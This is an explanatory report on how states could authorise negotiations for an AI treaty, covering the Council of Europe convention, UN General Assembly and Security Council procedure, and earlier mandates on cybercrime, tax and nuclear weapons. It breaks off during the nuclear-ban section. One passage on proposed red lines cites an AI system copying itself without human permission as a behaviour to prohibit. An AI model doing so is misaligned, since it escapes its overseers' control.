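# How States Could Authorise Negotiations on an AI Treaty: The UN General Assembly, the G7 and G20, and Summit Processes

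## What a negotiating mandate is and who can give one

A negotiating mandate is a decision by states to open talks on a treaty. It sets out the purpose of the talks, which subjects they cover, who takes part, how participants make decisions and when the talks should finish.

One organisation, the Council of Europe, has taken an artificial intelligence (AI) treaty from mandate to signature. This human rights organisation of 46 states, which is separate from the European Union, gave a committee a mandate that began in January 2022 and opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. As of early December 2026, no equivalent mandate exists for a general AI treaty open to all states.

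Several kinds of body can give a mandate. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can give one by resolution. The governing body of a smaller or more specialised organisation can give one within that organisation's field. A group of interested states can announce a conference and invite others. The G7 and G20, which are groups of large economies without a charter or a permanent secretariat, can commit their members politically and ask another body to open the talks.

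### From a political call to a treaty in force

A treaty usually starts with a political call from leaders, a parliament, a panel of experts or a campaign. This call does not oblige any state to attend talks. Governments then give a mandate, which is a decision to begin negotiations. After negotiations, the participating states adopt the text, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. A state that then signs the treaty shows that it intends to join and takes on a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, and in many countries it first needs a parliament's approval. The treaty enters into force once ratifications meet the threshold set in its text.

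The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules states follow when making treaties, went through these stages itself. According to the historical note in the United Nations' *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht* (1969), the Dutch edition of the convention, the General Assembly decided on 5 December 1966 to convene a conference that would "embody the results of its work in an international convention". In the same resolution, it asked the Secretary-General to hold one session early in 1968 and another early in 1969. It chose the place a year later, after Austria had offered to host both sessions. The conference adopted the text on 22 May 1969, states could sign it from the next day, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980, according to the opening note of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The mandated work took about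 two and a half years, and gathering the ratifications took more than ten.

### Why states seek a mandate that the law seldom requires

International law does not require any of this preparation. Under Article 6 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, "Every State possesses capacity to conclude treaties", and no other article makes negotiation depend on a resolution, UN approval or a minimum number of states. Two governments, or thirty, could therefore open treaty talks on AI next week.

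Treaty law requires anyone acting for a state to have that state's authority, normally in a document called full powers. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an unauthorised act has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. Full powers authorise one government's delegate, whereas a negotiating mandate is a joint decision by many governments to hold the talks.

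Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the states that drew up a treaty must by default consent to the adoption of its text. At an international conference, however, the default is two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. If 150 states vote, 100 of them can adopt a treaty over the objections of the other 50, though it will bind only the states that consent to it. Conference participants can instead choose consensus, under which a single formal objection blocks adoption, and they often do so in the mandate.

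A mandate is legally necessary only when states want an existing organisation to run the negotiations. The organisation's officials cannot run a drafting committee or spend money on it until their governing body authorises it, and Article 5 of the Vienna Convention preserves an organisation's own rules for treaties adopted inside it. Some participants, such as the European Union, also need internal authorisation before their negotiators can start.

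The other reasons to seek a mandate are political and practical. A government that wants an AI treaty can announce a conference, but it cannot make its rivals attend. The usual way to get them there is to involve them in the decision to negotiate. The mandate also brings a secretariat to circulate drafts and organise meetings, and a budget for interpreters and travel, without which poorer states tend to be absent. A deadline gives officials a reason to make concessions sooner. A government that voted to open the talks will also find it awkward to call the result illegitimate, even if it declines to join.

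A drawback of seeking a mandate is that governments opposed to the treaty get a say before drafting begins. They can demand a narrow subject, a weak instrument or a veto in exchange for their agreement, so much of the bargaining over a treaty is about its mandate.

### The parts of a mandate

Mandates vary in length and formality, but seven matters come up repeatedly. The terms of reference in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021) cover all seven in a few pages. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, issued them to the CAI, the committee that would draft the treaty.

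| Part | What it settles | The Council of Europe's AI mandate as first issued |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What the talks should produce | An "appropriate legal framework" on the development, design and application of AI |
| Legal force | Whether the result will bind | The framework "can be composed of a binding legal instrument", with further binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors |
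| Scope and exclusions | Which activities and risks the talks cover | All sectors, on the basis of the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law; no listed exclusions |
| Participants | Who attends, speaks and votes | All member states; the EU, Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States without a vote; Israel, companies and civil society groups as observers |
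| Decision rule | How the participants decide | One vote for each member state |
| Timetable | When they meet and finish | Three meetings in 2022, four in 2023; a legal instrument by 15 November 2023 |
| Funding | Who pays, and for what | About €174,000 for meetings in 2022 and €222,000 in 2023; one and a half secretariat posts |

### How the Council of Europe's mandate shaped its treaty

Before the Committee of Ministers authorised negotiations, an earlier committee had from September 2019 to the end of 2021 to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain (Council of Europe, *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, 2019). In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) traces the negotiating mandate to that committee's final paper of December 2021. Member governments thus knew roughly what they were authorising.

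They still left the largest question partly open, which was whether the treaty would be binding. The words "can be composed of" allowed a binding treaty but did not guarantee one, which probably made it easier for doubtful governments to let the talks begin. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the ministers requested a legally binding instrument on 30 June 2022, almost three months after the CAI's first meeting. When they renewed the mandate for 2024 and 2025, the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) listed the expected product as a draft framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets general duties and leaves detail to later instruments.

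The ministers' aim appears in the treaty almost word for word. They had asked for "general common principles", and the chapter of principles in the finished Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024, treaty series no. 225) opens with that phrase. The preamble includes their wish for something "conducive to innovation" and their idea of further instruments on specific issues. The obligations are correspondingly broad. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, oversight and accountability, and may count laws it already has towards this.

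The choice of forum limits a treaty most clearly in its scope. The ministers could authorise talks only on subjects within their own organisation's remit, and the Council of Europe acknowledges in the explanatory report that the convention does not try to regulate AI technologies as such, or every aspect of their use. The treaty excludes national defence, as does the organisation's founding statute, so no mandate from this body could have produced rules on military AI.

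The mandate did not cover other exclusions, so the negotiators settled them. Article 3 of the convention lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party can either apply the treaty's main chapters directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The compromise disappointed the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group that observed the talks. In CAIDP's *statement on AI Committee draft recommendation for Council of Europe AI Treaty*, its European director Karine Caunes objected that the text did not fully cover privately deployed systems, which she thought had the greatest impact. If the ministers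 had included private companies in the mandate, governments that wanted to exclude them would at least have had to reopen it.

States outside the Council of Europe could sign the convention only if they had taken part in the talks. Eleven did: seven from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), along with Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Article 30 of the convention opens signature to member states, to the non-members that took part in drafting, and to the EU. Any other state must wait until the treaty is in force and then needs an invitation, to which all the existing parties must agree. China, India and Brazil therefore cannot sign today. Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana seem to be in a similar position. The committee's web page, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, lists them as observers, but the explanatory report does not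 include them among the states that took part in the drafting.

The effect of the voting rule is harder to judge. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote in the committee and no seat among the ministers who adopted the text, but they could refuse to sign it. The only reservation the convention permits allows a federal state to limit the obligations it takes on for its constituent states or provinces. This suits the United States and Canada (and Switzerland, which does vote), so the members seem to have considered more than their own needs when drafting.

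The timetable slipped slightly. The CAI held its first meeting in April 2022 and its seventh in late October 2023. The seventh was the last meeting in the original plan, and the text was still unfinished with three weeks left before the deadline. The renewed mandate moved the deadline to 30 April 2024. The CAI then held three longer meetings, the last in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May. The negotiators met for 33 days in total.

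They did so on a small budget of just under €400,000 for 2022 and 2023, which covered travel, interpretation, translation and printing for the plenary, its steering bureau and working groups. The organisation paid the travel of one representative per member state, and two for the state that held the chair. Non-members paid for their own travel. A worldwide negotiation would cost more because it would involve four times as many states and six UN languages, but the cost of meetings is unlikely to prevent an AI treaty.

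### Where the convention stands

The convention is not in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Six of the eleven non-member states that joined the talks have not signed.

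Only the EU has ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which it did on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had to consent, and did so by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a declaration reproduced by the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU undertakes to apply the convention's main chapters to private companies through its AI Act. Norway has also chosen to apply those chapters directly, while Ukraine has opted for other measures.

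The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU can count towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, the three will probably have to come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside it. More than two years after the signing ceremony, none of those 19 has ratified. Negotiators wrote the text under the ministers' mandate in a little over two years, but the mandate did not oblige governments to sign or ratify it.

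### Proposals that would need a global mandate

Proposals for a worldwide AI treaty fall into three main groups, and each would call for a different decision at the outset.

One option is a global framework convention, in which states would agree on general duties, create institutions such as a regular conference of the parties, and negotiate detailed obligations later in protocols. This option requires the least substantive detail in the mandate, since the aim can stay broad. The difficult choices would be whether to cover military AI, whether to extend the duties to private developers, and whether to start work on the first protocol at once or wait for the convention. The convention would add little to the Council of Europe's existing one unless participation were open to all states.

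Another is a treaty on prohibited uses and behaviours. Prohibited uses are things people may not do with AI, such as mass surveillance, and prohibited behaviours are things an AI system must not do, such as copying itself without human permission. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists, former political leaders and civil society organisations launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026. The Council of Europe notes in its summary of the Framework Convention that national authorities may impose bans or moratoria on certain applications, but this leaves each party to set its own limits. A mandate to negotiate common limits would have to list candidates or set out a method for choosing them. It would also have to settle whether the result would be legally binding, because "agreement" can mean a treaty or a political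 declaration, and whether negotiators may deal with verification. Any limit that covers weapons would involve the states and forums that handle disarmament. As of December 2026, no worldwide negotiation on such a treaty has opened.

The most demanding proposal is a treaty to limit superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Such a treaty would have to govern development, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly exempts, and a ban that exempted military and security programmes would miss some of the most likely developers. The mandate would therefore have to cover the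 subjects that governments most want to exclude. It would also need to authorise work on inspection and on a definition precise enough for inspectors to apply. Which states took part would matter more than how many, since a hundred governments without advanced AI industries could adopt a ban without changing what AI laboratories do.

Some proposals would control the inputs to advanced AI instead of banning a result. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows two models from nuclear governance. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the largest training runs and monitor compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of the most advanced AI chips to any state without rules certified by the agency. Negotiators would need authority over export controls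 and data centre inspections, which foreign ministries seldom hold alone. They would also need freedom to revise technical thresholds. Belfield notes that the computing power threshold for extra scrutiny is meant to rise over time, so a mandate with a fixed figure could be out of date before the talks ended. The plan could begin without a worldwide mandate, because Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among allies through their national AI safety institutes and the AI summits.

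## How the General Assembly opens treaty negotiations

The UN General Assembly opens treaty negotiations with an ordinary resolution and has no special procedure for doing so. Its authority comes from the United Nations Charter. Under Article 10 it may discuss and make recommendations on any matter within the Charter's scope, and under Article 13 it is to encourage "the progressive development of international law". Article 22 allows it to create any subsidiary body it needs, including a committee to draft a treaty. All 193 UN member states belong to the Assembly, so it is the obvious place to seek a mandate for an AI treaty open to every state.

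### From a sponsor's draft to a resolution

The sponsor, a government or group of governments, writes the draft and submits it under an item on the Assembly's agenda. The item largely determines who handles the draft. Each September the Assembly divides its items between the plenary, where it meets as one body, and six Main Committees, which also include every member state.

*The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), the Swiss UN mission's guide to Assembly procedure, describes what happens next. The Secretariat translates and circulates the draft. Delegates then negotiate in informal meetings run by the sponsor or a facilitator. Where they cannot agree on new wording, they often reuse wording from earlier resolutions, so a cautious phrase in one year's AI resolution can be hard to improve on the next year. When a deal looks close, the text may go into a "silence procedure",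 under which it counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline.

Meanwhile, the sponsor looks for co-sponsors. Co-sponsorship has no legal effect, but undecided governments can see from a long list from several regions how the vote is likely to go. For drafts that go straight to the plenary, states can add their names until adoption, according to the United Nations' *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals*.

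The committees work to a tight calendar. In 2025 the Second Committee, which handles economic matters, began its general debate on 6 October and finished acting on drafts on 26 November, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Second Committee* (2025). The committee sent 41 draft resolutions to the plenary. A state that proposed a new and contentious treaty mandate in October would have about seven weeks to reach agreement on it, alongside 40 other texts, so it would have to do most of its persuading earlier in the year.

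A treaty mandate also costs money, and the Secretary-General must estimate how much before a committee can recommend it. The United Nations' *Documents relating to programme budget implications* sets out the procedure. Once the committee has approved the draft, the estimate goes to an advisory committee of budget experts and to the Fifth Committee, which handles the UN budget. The plenary can vote only after the Fifth Committee has informed the Assembly of the cost. Sponsors sometimes write "within available resources" into a draft to avoid this process, but Ruder and colleagues note that the Secretariat can still issue a cost statement. Several years of negotiation in six languages would be hard to fund from an existing budget.

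Committees adopt drafts by consensus unless a state asks for a vote. Any state may ask for a recorded vote, which documents each government's position. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, opponents can also propose amendments. Members vote on these before the draft itself, so a majority could change "negotiate" to "consider" at the last minute. Opponents can move to adjourn the debate, which prevents a vote on the draft if the motion passes, or ask for separate votes on individual paragraphs.

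The Second Committee held paragraph votes on a tax convention text in November 2024. According to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*, the European Union requested votes on two paragraphs and objected that one of them did not mention consensus. Both paragraphs were kept, although 48 states voted against one and 47 against the other. Only nine states then voted against the whole text, while 46 abstained, so most of the opposition was visible only in the paragraph votes.

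The plenary normally confirms a committee's drafts without debate, and it votes on those that the committee put to a vote. The plenary tally usually differs little from the committee's. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, a 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons passed in committee by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and in the plenary a month later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

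### Why the choice of committee matters for AI

AI falls within the remit of at least four Main Committees. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security. The Second handles economic development, including digital technology. The Third handles human rights and crime, and the Sixth handles international law.

Each committee has its own specialists and habits. Ruder and colleagues note that many heads of delegation in the First Committee also represent their countries at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and that most Sixth Committee delegates are lawyers. In the Second Committee, the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, submits most of the draft resolutions. A government that wanted a treaty on AI weapons would therefore go to the First Committee. If it went to the Second, it would probably get a treaty about access, training and funding.

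The committees' remits also limit a treaty's scope, as the Council of Europe's remit limited its convention. The draft on AI governance that Russia brought to the Second Committee in November 2026 dealt only with non-military uses, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A treaty on superintelligence would have to cover both companies and armed forces, and no single committee is well placed to authorise that.

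A sponsor can avoid the problem by submitting the draft under an agenda item that the Assembly has kept for the plenary. Governments usually negotiate these drafts before submitting them, and can do so at any time of year, whereas most committees meet only from September to December. The Assembly took this route in August 2025 when it created a scientific panel and a discussion forum on AI. This also looks like the best route for a general framework convention, although the sponsor would have to organise the negotiations without a committee's chair and calendar.

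### How the Assembly counts votes

Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, decisions on "important questions" require two thirds of the members present and voting. These questions include recommendations on maintaining international peace and security, budgetary questions, and elections to the Security Council. All other decisions, including a decision to add a new category of important question, require a simple majority of those present and voting. A simple majority is always enough in the Main Committees.

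"Present and voting" means casting a vote for or against. Under Rule 86 of the UN General Assembly's rules, states that abstain count as not voting, so an abstention hinders a draft less than a vote against it. The only other minimum is the quorum, which requires a majority of members, currently 97, to be present for a decision. A tie in committee defeats a draft at once. After a tie in the plenary, members vote again within 48 hours, and a second tie defeats the draft.

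The vote on Russia's AI draft shows how much the threshold can matter. The Second Committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Those 79 states were well short of half the UN's members, but they were 58 per cent of the 136 that voted for or against, which was enough. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 votes.

The voting threshold for an AI treaty mandate in the plenary is unclear. A mandate about development or human rights would need only a simple majority. If it covered weapons, opponents could argue that it was a recommendation on peace and security and needed a two-thirds majority. They could also ask the Assembly to make AI treaties a new category of important question, which would require two thirds, but they would need a majority to win that vote.

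Funding a mandate is a separate decision, and budgetary questions require a two-thirds majority. A group with more than a third of the votes could in theory let a mandate pass and then block its funding. The 57 states that opposed the Russian draft would have been enough. However, Ruder and colleagues report that the Fifth Committee works by consensus and rarely votes, so opponents are more likely to bargain for fewer meetings than to block the funds.

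Sponsors often try for consensus even when they have the votes, because a treaty needs governments to join it later. Consensus has become harder to reach. In 2017 Ruder and colleagues wrote that the Second Committee adopted its resolutions mostly by consensus. On 24 November 2026 it voted on nine of 12 drafts, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), and the next day it voted on 12 of 13. Very few objectors are needed to force a vote. Argentina and the United States were the only opponents of a 2025 text on digital technology for development, according to the UN General Assembly's list of the committee's votes. The sponsor of an AI mandate should expect a vote and count its likely supporters beforehand.

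### What a resolution obliges states to do

A resolution that opens negotiations does not oblige any state to take part in them. The Charter gives the Assembly power to recommend, however strong the wording of a resolution. In a 2025 First Committee text, sponsors used the word "Demands" to introduce a requirement for human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The text received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, but it put no nuclear-armed state under a legal duty to comply (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

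Unlike most General Assembly resolutions, the Assembly's decisions on the UN budget bind member states. Under Article 17 of the United Nations Charter, members must pay the organisation's expenses in the shares the Assembly sets. A government that voted against an AI mandate could stay away from the talks and reject the treaty, but would still owe its share of whatever the UN budget spent on the meetings. The Secretariat also has to carry out the Assembly's instructions, so the meetings would take place even if opponents stayed away.

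### Which UN bodies can draft a treaty

After the Assembly decides to act on a subject, it usually gives the work to one of four kinds of body.

| Body | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Group of governmental experts | Usually 15 to 25 states, which the Secretary-General selects | Studies a subject and reports; can suggest what a treaty should contain, but does not normally draft one |
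| Open-ended working group | Any member state | Usually discusses and reports; drafts a treaty if its mandate includes that task |
| Ad hoc committee or intergovernmental negotiating committee | Any member state | Usually drafts the treaty and sends it to the Assembly or a conference for adoption |
| Diplomatic conference | All the states that the Assembly invites | Completes and adopts the text under its own rules of procedure; can also do the drafting |

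"Open-ended" means that any member state can join, regardless of how long the group lasts. A group of experts is small enough to work through technical material, which could help define a dangerous AI capability. But about 170 governments have no seat in it, and they may want to reopen every issue when they receive its report.

A body's name is only a rough guide to what it may do, which depends on the wording of its mandate. In the tax talks, the Assembly first asked an ad hoc committee to write terms of reference, and a separate intergovernmental committee then took over to negotiate the convention. For cybercrime, an ad hoc committee drafted the convention itself. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, created an open-ended working group in 2014 to draft a treaty on business and human rights. The expert group on autonomous weapons that meets in Geneva belongs to the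 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and any party to that convention can take part.

### How the wording changes the mandate

A resolution begins with preambular paragraphs, which give the background, and continues with numbered operative paragraphs, which contain the decisions. Only an operative paragraph can open treaty negotiations, and the paragraph that does so usually begins with "Decides".

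The Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, mentions negotiations but does not mandate them. Its preamble notes "the calls by the Secretary-General to commence negotiations". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, complained that the resolution simply encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without indicating what form these should take. States adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the Assembly's record. The majority was so large partly because the text committed its supporters to very little.

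Mandates to "consider", "discuss" or "exchange views" are the weakest. A body can fulfil one by holding meetings and submitting a report, even if its members agree on nothing. These mandates still give governments time to learn the subject and find allies, but a government that wants to delay negotiations can also vote for one.

A mandate to "elaborate elements" goes further. The participants write down what a treaty might contain, such as definitions and prohibitions. The result can closely resemble a draft treaty, but they have no authority to turn it into one, so a further political decision is needed. The CCW's expert group had such a mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The consensus requirement gave every participant a veto over the elements. In September 2026,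 128 countries in the group agreed on a text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

This extra stage can take years. In June 2015 the Assembly set up a preparatory committee to recommend elements for a treaty on the high seas, and it did not convene the conference to draft the treaty until December 2017. The preparatory work was probably useful, because the negotiators began with a list of topics that most governments already knew. Sponsors of an AI treaty who accept an "elements" mandate should still try to have it set a date for the next decision.

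A General Assembly mandate opens treaty negotiations if it requires participants to produce a treaty, rather than only material for one. In December 2016 the Assembly decided to convene a conference "to negotiate a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons", and the conference adopted a treaty in July 2017. A mandate to "elaborate a convention" also opens negotiations, but a mandate to "elaborate elements" does not, because the elements are only material for a treaty.

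Small changes can weaken even this wording. If the text calls for an "instrument" without the words "legally binding", negotiators may end up with a declaration. "A possible instrument" leaves open whether there will be one. The Council of Europe's ministers decided on legal force after their talks had begun, but doing so in an Assembly of 193 states could require another full round of votes.

### Other UN bodies that can open talks

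The UN's specialised agencies, which are separate organisations with their own treaties and members, can also open negotiations within their own fields. The World Health Organization's assembly can adopt conventions by a two-thirds vote, and it adopted one on tobacco control in 2003 and one on pandemics in 2025. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, can also adopt conventions, but for AI it chose a non-binding recommendation on ethics in 2021.

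The UN Environment Assembly, in which all UN members sit, governs the UN Environment Programme. In March 2022 it authorised an intergovernmental committee to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. It could perhaps authorise similar negotiations on the energy and water that data centres use. None of these bodies could authorise negotiations on a general AI treaty without stretching its remit, but any of them could start negotiations on a narrower treaty sooner than the General Assembly could.

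### What the Security Council can impose without a treaty

The Security Council can create legal duties for states without their signature or ratification. Its 15 members include five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), each of which can veto a decision. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions.

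The Security Council usually deals with particular conflicts, but in resolution 1540 it made general rules. It adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004, out of concern that terrorists might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must refrain from helping non-state actors get such weapons, must have and enforce laws that bar those actors from getting them, and must control its borders and exports. A Council committee reviews states' reports. Negotiating a treaty with the same content would have taken years, and some governments would have stayed out.

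The duties in resolution 1540 already apply when a terrorist group uses AI to design a biological weapon. The Council could go further and require every state to make companies secure the most dangerous AI models against theft. Like resolution 1540, this rule would restrict criminals and private companies more than the permanent members' own armed forces. A limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build would be much harder to pass, because the United States and China have the leading AI companies and either could veto it.

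Some governments also object to the Security Council making general law at all. During the 2004 debate India, which was not then a member, warned against the Council taking on legislative functions. An AI resolution would meet the same objection, probably more strongly, because most countries would have to apply rules written by a few states that include the main AI powers. The Council would also have to stay willing to enforce those rules, and states were slow to carry out resolution 1540 even though nobody had voted against it.

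## How earlier UN mandates were won and what came of them

Since 2009, governments have used UN bodies to open treaty talks on the arms trade, nuclear weapons, cybercrime, plastic pollution and tax. The first three talks produced treaties, and the other two are still going on. All of them had powerful opponents, as talks on AI would. The General Assembly authorised all the talks except those on plastics, which the UN Environment Assembly authorised.

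| Treaty | Sponsors | Mandate | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | Decision rule in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Russia | Resolution 74/247, December 2019 | 79, 60, 33 | Two thirds if consensus fails |
| Tax | African Group | Resolutions 78/230, December 2023, and 79/235, December 2024 | 125, 48, 9, then 125, 9, 46 (both in committee) | None in the mandate; the committee can vote |
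| Nuclear weapons ban | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa | Resolution 71/258, December 2016 | 113, 35, 13 | Majority voting under Assembly rules |
| Arms trade | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya, United Kingdom | Resolution 64/48, December 2009 | 151, 1, 20 | Consensus |
| Plastics | Peru, Rwanda | Environment Assembly resolution 5/14, March 2022 | No vote (consensus) | Still in dispute |

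### Cybercrime: the outvoted states stayed

Russia had wanted a UN cybercrime treaty for years. The United States and the EU countries preferred the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Russia has never joined it, partly because one article lets police obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government. Western governments argued that a second treaty was unnecessary and that authoritarian states would use it against their critics. In December 2019 Russia put its draft resolution to the vote anyway. It passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, so the support of two fifths of the UN's members was enough to open the talks.

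Resolution 74/247 contained no decision rule for the drafting committee. The Assembly added one in May 2021, in resolution 75/282. The rule, proposed by Brazil, required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance once efforts at consensus had failed. The 60 states that lost the 2019 vote could now block any text with fewer than 120 votes in favour, provided they all attended and voted against it.

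They did attend. A treaty written without them would still have affected their citizens and technology companies, because other governments would have relied on it when asking for data. Russia's draft of the convention listed more than 20 offences, some of which covered extremist or subversive speech. The final text has 11, mostly hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran tried to delete a paragraph barring states from reading the treaty as permission to suppress human rights. It lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The committee then agreed the whole text by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024.

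The UN convention is much closer to the Budapest Convention than to Russia's draft, but the opponents did not get everything they wanted. Governments can use the UN convention to request electronic evidence about any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime had nothing to do with computers. Human rights groups and technology companies objected to this until the end.

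Many of the governments that voted against the talks on a cybercrime convention have since signed it. Australia and Belgium did so at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, and Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway followed in 2026, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the Dutch government's treaty database. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, counted 72 signatories after the ceremony, including Iran, North Korea and several of their adversaries. The United States did not sign there but had not ruled out signing.

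Ratification has been slower. The convention needs 40 ratifications, according to *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*, a guide by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital. Azerbaijan and Vietnam ratified in April 2026. Between mid-May and the end of September, the Dutch government's treaty database recorded 20 new signatures and no new ratifications. The drafting committee still meets to prepare rules for the future conference of the parties and to discuss what additional protocols might cover, so Russia may get another chance to add the offences it failed to include.

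### Tax: the United States walked out

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has produced most of the rules on taxing multinational companies, in recent years with the G20's backing. The African Group, the bloc of African states at the UN, wanted a forum where every country had a vote, and pursued it in stages. Its resolution 77/244 of December 2022 passed without a vote because it only began discussions and asked the Secretary-General to report on the options. In 2023 the group chose one of those options, a framework convention, and proposed a committee to write its terms of reference.

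The United Kingdom responded with an amendment to change "framework convention" to "framework", which would have removed the commitment to a treaty. The Second Committee rejected it by 107 votes to 55, with 16 abstentions, and then approved the African Group's text by 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*. The American delegate said the new process would duplicate and undermine a reform that 141 jurisdictions already supported. South Africa's delegate attacked the monopoly of "rich country clubs" over tax rules. The Swiss delegate probably made the best argument against the text, that many countries would not apply rules written by a simple majority.

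The opponents were in a weaker position than those on cybercrime. The 48 states made up 28 per cent of those voting for or against, too few to block anything even under a two-thirds rule. Only consensus would have protected them, and they spent the next year asking for it, but the African Group declined. The committee approved the terms of reference in November 2024. According to the United Nations, the American delegate complained that the terms still did not specify how the negotiators would take decisions, and New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, regretted that the resolution did not mention consensus. Those four countries voted against, along with Argentina, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The EU's members, which had opposed the 2023 text, abstained. They seem to have concluded that the talks would happen and that it was better to be on reasonable terms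 with the majority.

On 3 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump returned to office, the US delegate told the negotiating committee's first meeting that the United States was withdrawing, invited others to do the same, and left. No other delegation followed. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025), the committee kept voting as a fallback and carried on with a three-year plan for a framework convention and two protocols. One protocol will deal with taxing cross-border services and the other with tax disputes. *Inside the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), gives 2027 as the deadline for all three texts.

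By March 2026 the committee had completed four of its nine planned sessions, and work was under way on first full drafts, according to the United Nations (2026). The fifth session opened in New York on 3 August. Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026) reports that the African Group defended the draft articles on objectives and principles there as a faithful copy of the terms of reference. Having already won a detailed mandate, the group could use it to resist changes.

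It is too early to know whether the convention will matter without the United States, where many of the largest multinationals are based. A country can tax a foreign company's sales in its own territory even if that company's government objects, but that government may retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services after the United States broke off trade talks over it. A UN treaty would not have changed the balance of power between the two countries.

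### The nuclear weapons ban: every nuclear-armed state stayed away

The sponsors of the nuclear ban wanted a treaty that would stigmatise nuclear weapons, much as earlier treaties had stigmatised landmines, and did not expect nuclear-armed states to join at first. They were tired of forums where those states could block progress. When the First Committee voted on the mandate in October 2016, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. The plenary adopted the mandate that December as resolution 71/258.

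None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference. On its first morning, in March 2017, the American ambassador and about 20 other delegations protested against it outside the Assembly hall. Nearly all US allies also boycotted the talks. The only NATO member to attend was the Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed the government to go.

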